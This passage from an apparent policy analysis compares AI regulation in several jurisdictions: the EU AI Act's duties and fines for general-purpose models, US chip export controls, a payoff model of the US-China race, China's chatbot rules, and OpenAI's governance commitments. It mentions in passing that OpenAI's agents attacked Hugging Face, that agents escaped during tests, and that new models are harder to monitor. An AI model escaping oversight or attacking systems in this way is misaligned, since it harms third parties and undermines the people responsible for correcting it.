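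The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit Stigler's account very well either. He expected established companies to seek rules that keep newcomers out, but the bill places its heaviest duties on the largest developers and lets small ones grow before most of its rules apply. Companies also disagree, as the rival donations show, so a legislator who wants stricter rules can find an ally inside the industry.

The record better supports a weaker version of the capture claim, in which companies often fail to stop a popular bill but succeed in removing the parts that would burden them most. SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and New York's bill lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. This kind of influence is easiest when few voters are watching, and it wouldn't show up in a vote of 99 to 1.

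The industry's defeats in Congress came when senators refused to take power away from the states. Many senators could defend that refusal on principle, and it imposed no new duty on any company. They have yet to vote on whether an official should be able to stop a frontier model, which would be a better test of the companies' influence.

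## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a developer that refuses. The US Congress has yet to vote on a similar power. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021. On paper, the EU now has much stronger rules for frontier developers than any American state, but it took more than five years to make them enforceable.

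### How general-purpose models came under the Act

The 2021 proposal had little to do with frontier developers. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as border control. When the European Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

General-purpose models have no single use, so they fitted badly into this scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. The European Parliament's June 2023 position included separate duties for companies that build such models, and the final Act kept separate rules for them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Models that were already on the market in August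 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, companies therefore had a legal duty that nobody could punish them for neglecting. The Commission relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's complaint that larger companies were hesitant to share information, including an already compulsory summary of training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in the same period as very cooperative, though Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents the companies. Both accounts may be true, since companies can have a good relationship with a regulator while sharing little information. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission would not have enforcement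 powers for about another three weeks.

### What a provider must do

Under the Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is that model's provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

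Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The dangers they must address include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

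The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53. GPT-4 probably exceeded the Act's threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equal capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models.

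### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and an instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is open to many interpretations. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

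Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are carrying it out. Some reports make it easy to confuse this Code with a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content, which more than 180 organisations have signed.

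Under the safety chapter, each company writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, much as in California. In the EU, however, the Commission can reject that judgment and require the company to do more. Signing the Code also benefits a company, because the Commission must take the company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

### Fines and recalls

*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, denying it access to a model it wants to evaluate, or ignoring an order to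 reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

In the model at the start, these powers raise *r*, the chance that a rule makes an unwilling developer use a safety method, by more than any American law has. But they have two weaknesses. First, a contested case could last for years, because the Commission must hear the company before fining it and the EU's highest court can then cancel or reduce the fine. Second, a company that dislikes an order can keep its model out of Europe and still sell it elsewhere, which would leave Europeans exposed to an accident that starts abroad. Supporters of the Act hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies find it simplest to follow European rules everywhere.

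### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Some may have had a valid reason, since older models have until 2027 to comply. Even so, judging by the number, many companies seem to have ignored a fairly easy duty while nobody could fine them for it.

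Providers of general-purpose models must answer the AI Office's requests for information, even though the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and one that refuses can be fined. Some other parts of the Act do allow a company to decline a simple request. No company has a comparable duty to answer the American testing institute.

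In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can examine models without relying entirely on what companies tell it.

The following month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests publicly at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act mainly regulates models that companies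 put on the market. But under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must deal with risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale. This wording favours the Commission, at least for companies that already sell such models in Europe.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

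Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected that developers didn't always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The European reporting duty is still working better than California's, under which officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack. However, companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

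Constantin's article describes an investigation of the two companies, but the Commission had only requested information, and in November Virkkunen still called investigations a possible next step. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator to reach decisions that must hold up in court, but someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years would consider it a long delay.

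In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several European nonprofits and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to use the Act's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Commission will struggle to tell false assurances from true ones.

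### What the Omnibus delayed and left alone

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules for models, the EU postponed the older rules for high-risk uses. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, sets out the old and new dates:

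| Rules | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as law enforcement and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
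| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendments also weakened companies' duty to train staff about AI. Companies must now take steps to help staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff learn enough.

The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to standards bodies, which hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and to member states, which had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. Critics saw the delay as a retreat under pressure from foreign competition. Whichever explanation is right, the sceptic's prediction about durability came true for these rules, since legislators postponed them just before they were due to take effect. Their lead time has grown to more than six and a half years.

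The prediction has so far failed for general-purpose models. One probable reason is that developers had a Code to follow before their duties began, so nobody could argue that the rules were impossible to apply. Another is that the Commission has its own enforcement staff in Brussels and didn't have to wait for 27 governments to appoint theirs.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly when it wants to. The package went from proposal to law in about eight months, and the new ban took effect four months later. But amending a law is easier than writing one, and few politicians want to defend software that digitally undresses people without their consent.

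### Two problems with timing a law

Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, the lag between slow legislation and fast technology, but it would also force lawmakers to decide with less information. This tradeoff follows from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in the early 1980s. When a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to write good rules for it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

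If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act within a year, the law would have contained almost nothing about the models that now worry people most. It would have been out of date within months, though lawmakers could have amended it later. The slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to see ChatGPT and respond.

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them. In the first round, 18 of 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. About one in ten expected governments to severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years,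 though nearly half thought this desirable.

These answers support the sceptic, but they come from a small group. The researchers invited 203 people, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the problem. Very few worked in industry. One respondent rejected the premise, arguing that regulation sets out a society's values and that new technology should adapt to them.

When the researchers asked the experts what would keep European AI regulation up to date, the most popular answer was enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities, which 84 per cent rated as important. Only 61 per cent said the same of defining AI in terms that don't depend on a particular technology. On this view, whether the Act stays up to date depends more on whether the Commission can hire people who understand the models of 2027 than on how well lawmakers predicted the future in 2023.

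Eighty per cent of the same experts disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry standards, self-assessment and codes of practice for general-purpose models. They answered a year before the Code of Practice appeared, but their objection applies to any system in which companies set most of the details.

### How far AI moves while a law is pending

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much AI changes during a law's lead time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

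If a law takes *L* months to become enforceable and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time. For the AI Act, *L* is about 63 months, from April 2021 to August 2026. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles nine times and grows roughly 500-fold. If models could at first do half of the tasks that take a person ten seconds, by the end they could do half of those that take almost an hour and a half.

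California's SB 53 took effect about 12 months after it was introduced. At the faster recent doubling time of four months, that is three doublings, or eightfold growth. At a doubling time of seven months, growth would be just over threefold.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Counting from the Parliament's position of June 2023 gives about 37 months and growth of roughly 40-fold. Even by that count, AI changed far more while the EU prepared its rules than while California did. California's law also requires much less, so how quickly it passed isn't evidence that the EU could have passed the AI Act in a year.

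The time horizon is a limited measure of what regulators face. Software tasks with clear scores are easier to automate than most real work, and success half the time isn't good enough for many jobs. METR wrote in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows exactly how fast the newest models are improving. A horizon 500 times as long also doesn't mean 500 times the danger, since a modest improvement in virology might matter more than several doublings in software.

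### Which rules go out of date

The arithmetic also doesn't account for how outdated a law becomes, which depends on what the law requires. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to report an accident, applies as easily to a model from 2030 as to one from 2025. Article 55 requires providers to use testing methods that reflect "the state of the art", so the tests should improve without a new law. The Act doesn't mention AI agents as a separate category, but the Commission considers its definitions broad enough to cover them. Lawmakers had barely heard of agents when they wrote the Act, but it still gave the AI Office a way to question companies about them three years later.

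A fixed threshold can become outdated much faster. Suppose better training methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After three years, developers could match a model that once needed 10^25 operations with about 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would lead developers to train many unremarkable models above the threshold, so the AI Office would have to supervise more companies while missing some dangerous models.

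The Act allows for this better than the American proposals do. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. This doesn't take new legislation, although the Parliament and the member states can object. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could only raise the threshold. The Commission must still notice that the threshold has become obsolete, and it can designate a dangerous smaller model only if it knows that the model exists.

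## Chip export controls and the argument from competition with China

The EU may have found it easier to write strict rules for frontier developers because few of them are European. Most are American or Chinese, and politicians in both countries want their own companies to win. According to the race argument, a country that restricts its own developers loses ground to a rival that doesn't, so neither country will do it. But rivalry with China also led the US to impose export controls on AI chips, which took effect within weeks, and violators can face prison.

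### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to bind their developers to strict safety rules. If only one country does so, it may lose the lead, which on average costs it six points and gives its rival six. Each country that leaves its developers free also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, at an expected cost of four points to each. With the American payoff first, the outcomes are:

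| | China binds | China doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| United States binds | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| United States doesn't bind | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If China binds its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 2 without rules of its own and 0 with them. If China doesn't, the United States gets −8 without rules and −10 with them. The United States does better without rules whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So neither adopts rules and each gets −8, though both would get 0 if they both adopted them.

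These numbers are invented, and the result depends on six being more than four. Racing is worthwhile only while the expected value of the lead exceeds the expected harm from one country's unrestricted developers.

The expected loss from strict rules depends on how close the rival is. If the lead is worth ten points and the rules have a 60 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss is six points. But if the United States is a year ahead and the rules would delay its companies by two months, the chance might be only 20 per cent. The expected loss would then be two points, less than the four points of harm the rules would prevent, so the United States should adopt them whatever China does. A very light rule also has a small expected loss. California's SB 53 mostly requires documents, which are unlikely to make anyone lose a lead over China, yet Trump cited a race with adversaries when he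 ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws.

The answer also depends on the amount of expected harm. If each country's unbound developers cause seven points of expected harm instead of four, both countries do better to bind them. Someone who estimates the harm at zero sees no dilemma, because on that estimate a race harms no one. People who disagree about racing with China may therefore really be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

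When a country does benefit from racing, both countries would still gain from an agreement that each could check. Suppose both promise to bind their developers and one cheats. If nobody notices, the cheat gets 2. If the other country notices in time and frees its own developers, the cheat gets −8. If the chance of being caught this way is *s*, cheating yields 2 − 10*s* on average, which is less than the 0 from keeping the promise once *s* exceeds 20 per cent. So inspectors needn't catch every violation, though they would need a much better chance if the lead were worth more. Counting chips, which fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, would probably be easier than checking what software a company runs on them.

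Information can also make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to finish sooner. In the model, the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is barely behind has a strong reason to take risks. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that a rival is obeying the rules without revealing how good its AI models are.

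### Who accepts the argument

Trump has used the race argument for most of his second term. "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins," he told reporters in November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay at the frontier. But two months earlier he had said these companies could slow their research whenever they liked, as 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported.

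Companies and investors make the argument too. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that China stood to benefit from the patchwork of American state laws. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West wouldn't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the competition argument for people who fear AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work at the most dangerous moment, whereas a close race would leave none. That gives a government reason to protect its lead, but the lead helps safety only if the leader slows down and gives up some of it.

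Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the stakes that make the race seem necessary also make it likely to end in war. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rival has every reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Grace and Carlsmith also reject the claim that countries must race. Their models of mutual restraint resemble the case above in which danger outweighs the lead. Some politicians reject the claim too, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

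### Export controls without a new law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power on 7 October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The chip restrictions took effect two weeks later. BIS could act so quickly because it didn't need a vote in Congress and issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage, so concern about runaway AI played little part.

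The controls have changed many times since:

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China | Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, also covering Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Nvidia designed the weaker H20, and Chinese companies rented chips in other countries |
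| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | BIS tightened checks on chip factories a month later |
| January 2025 | The diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government reversed course within months, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips and none had shipped |
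| November 2026 | Licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Companies got 90 days to adjust |

The first limits covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced the data speed and kept the power. A year later, BIS closed this gap by basing the limit mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores 15,832. Nvidia then built the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model. Any fixed threshold encourages this kind of redesign, but BIS took only a year to revise its rule, and Nvidia had to obey each version.

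BIS's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. A few months earlier, investigators had found parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, which wasn't allowed to buy them.

### The diffusion rule and the chip sales

The diffusion rule of January 2025 was the Biden administration's most ambitious attempt to control where powerful AI could be built. It sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries could import advanced chips freely. Buyers in China and other countries under American arms embargoes would almost never get a licence. Every other country had a default chip allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance),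 equal to about 50,000 H100s.

The rule also covered AI models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that a developer would have needed a licence, or an exemption, to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government imposed this duty directly on frontier developers without a new statute. But the duty concerned theft and foreign access, so a developer could still have trained and released a dangerous model at home.

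Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, but BIS announced two days earlier that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Like Biden's reporting requirement, it lost its force soon after a change of president.

Trump tightened the controls and then loosened them. His officials blocked the H20 in April 2025, but by August they had agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for the government receiving a share of the revenue. In December he allowed sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and almost seven times that of the H20.

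Lau and colleagues report that the approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The records cover AMD chips as well as Nvidia's. If all 880,000 had been H200s in a single cluster, running at 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could have performed 10^26 operations in a little over three days.

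The American government had approved the sales, so American enforcement wasn't the reason none of the chips had shipped by May. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November 2026 Trump said that he wanted only older chips to go to China and could accept none going at all, but that without them China would make its own (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He may be right that sales slow the growth of China's chip industry. Still, it is hard to justify opposing safety rules because they might reduce the United States' lead while approving sales that could reduce it much more.

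### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. After 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the October 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but did not make clear whether renting counted.

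BIS addressed this in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. They must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes the exporters know of a violation. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there may file monthly reports instead, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

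Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H200s. At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips for the largest training runs, at least from one data centre or a linked group of them. It doesn't cover chips in the United States, because those aren't exports. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so a later administration could approve most of them without changing the rule.

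A court may strike down the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had long advised companies that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. BIS now claims that it already had this authority, and that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these sales. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good reason to sue.

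Congress may settle the matter by writing some of these controls into law. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add chip provisions to the annual defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties support adding restrictions. The push followed reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had close ties to a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Preemption failed to get into the annual defence bill a year earlier. Lawmakers agree far more on limiting China than on limiting American AI companies.

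### What the controls achieved

The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, while a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

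Chinese companies built strong models despite the scarcity of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 limits. BIS blocked the H800 a year after setting those limits, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips. V3 is therefore evidence of a badly drawn limit as well as good engineering.

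Smuggling also weakened the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. BIS has few people to track chips after they leave the United States, and its record with known suspects is mixed. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, but after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. The department says it followed proper procedure.

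In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. We can't tell how much of this gap the controls caused, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the United States is still ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the game above, a gap of this size means the United States could adopt modest rules and stay ahead, but would lose its lead during a long halt.

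Export controls apply to chip sellers and data centres, and they take effect faster than any other policy considered so far. They don't require AI developers to make their models safer, so they leave *r* in the earlier model almost unchanged. They could improve safety indirectly by widening the American lead, which could make it easier for Washington to regulate its own developers, but so far Washington hasn't used its lead to do this.

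### China's binding rules

China had binding AI rules before the United States did, although the race argument assumes that China won't restrain its companies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. Regulators published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect that August. Going from draft to taking effect took about four months, compared with a year for SB 53 and more than five years for the EU's AI Act.

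China's 2023 rules require companies to use lawful training data and prevent forbidden content. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators approve a chatbot before the public can use it, a stronger power than any American state has. A 2024 technical standard asks developers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable.

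Most of this testing concerns what a chatbot might say. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", but a model that passes every political question may still be able to help someone write malicious code. The rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, these rules would have done little to prevent it.

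Companies also softened the rules. The April draft would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version asked them to take effective measures to improve it. The Chinese government wanted a competitive industry as well as control over speech.

These rules show that a government can bind its developers despite competition when it cares enough about the harm. Beijing may still care less about losing control of AI than about losing control of public debate. But the risk of losing control of AI is familiar to Chinese officials. In 2019, a Chinese standards committee warned in a white paper that autonomous algorithms might begin to improve themselves.

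### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's officials began their own talks in September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Trump and Xi then agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

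*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military actions without human involvement. VOA reported that neither government had put this in a written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither had explained how it would work. The game predicts that a country would break an unwritten promise that nobody can check if it gained by doing so.

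Officials planned a formal round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It isn't clear from public reports whether they held it. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted to define a serious risk first, then agree on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The piece also quoted Jerry McNerney, the California senator behind SB 813, who suggested his state could start cooperating with China before Washington did.

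Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he feels confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This fits the game, in which a country with a safe lead loses less by holding back. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

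Even a modest hotline between the United States and China would depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for warning each other. The United States has made a poor start. SB 53 didn't lead to a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the White House's reporting mandate carries no penalty. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might learn of it from China before the company reported it.

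## Existing legal powers used on AI companies without new legislation

The Commerce Department could restrict chip exports within weeks because it already had the legal power to do so. Other officials also have powers over AI companies that predate those companies. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used theirs, without new legislation, to set conditions on how OpenAI governs itself. One of those conditions concerns a committee that can stop the release of a model.

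### Why two states could bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity can't simply give its assets to investors, and state attorneys general are responsible for preventing this. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

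By 2024 OpenAI wanted a more conventional structure so it could raise money more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the nonprofit in that plan as an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking how OpenAI planned to transfer its charitable assets.

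Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, and the company's investors did not want to wait out a long lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its first plan and proposed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Jennings approved the revised plan on 28 October 2025, just over a year after she began. Bonta said his own investigation took a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). SB 53 took about as long to become enforceable, but it applied to every large developer.

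### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's main promises are in a memorandum that it signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025):

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.
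- The committee can require safety measures and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own right to appoint directors.
- Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The power to halt a release goes further than anything in SB 53. But it belongs to a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, so an attorney general who thinks a model is too dangerous can't order the committee to use it. How much the power constrains the company therefore depends on how independent the nonprofit is.

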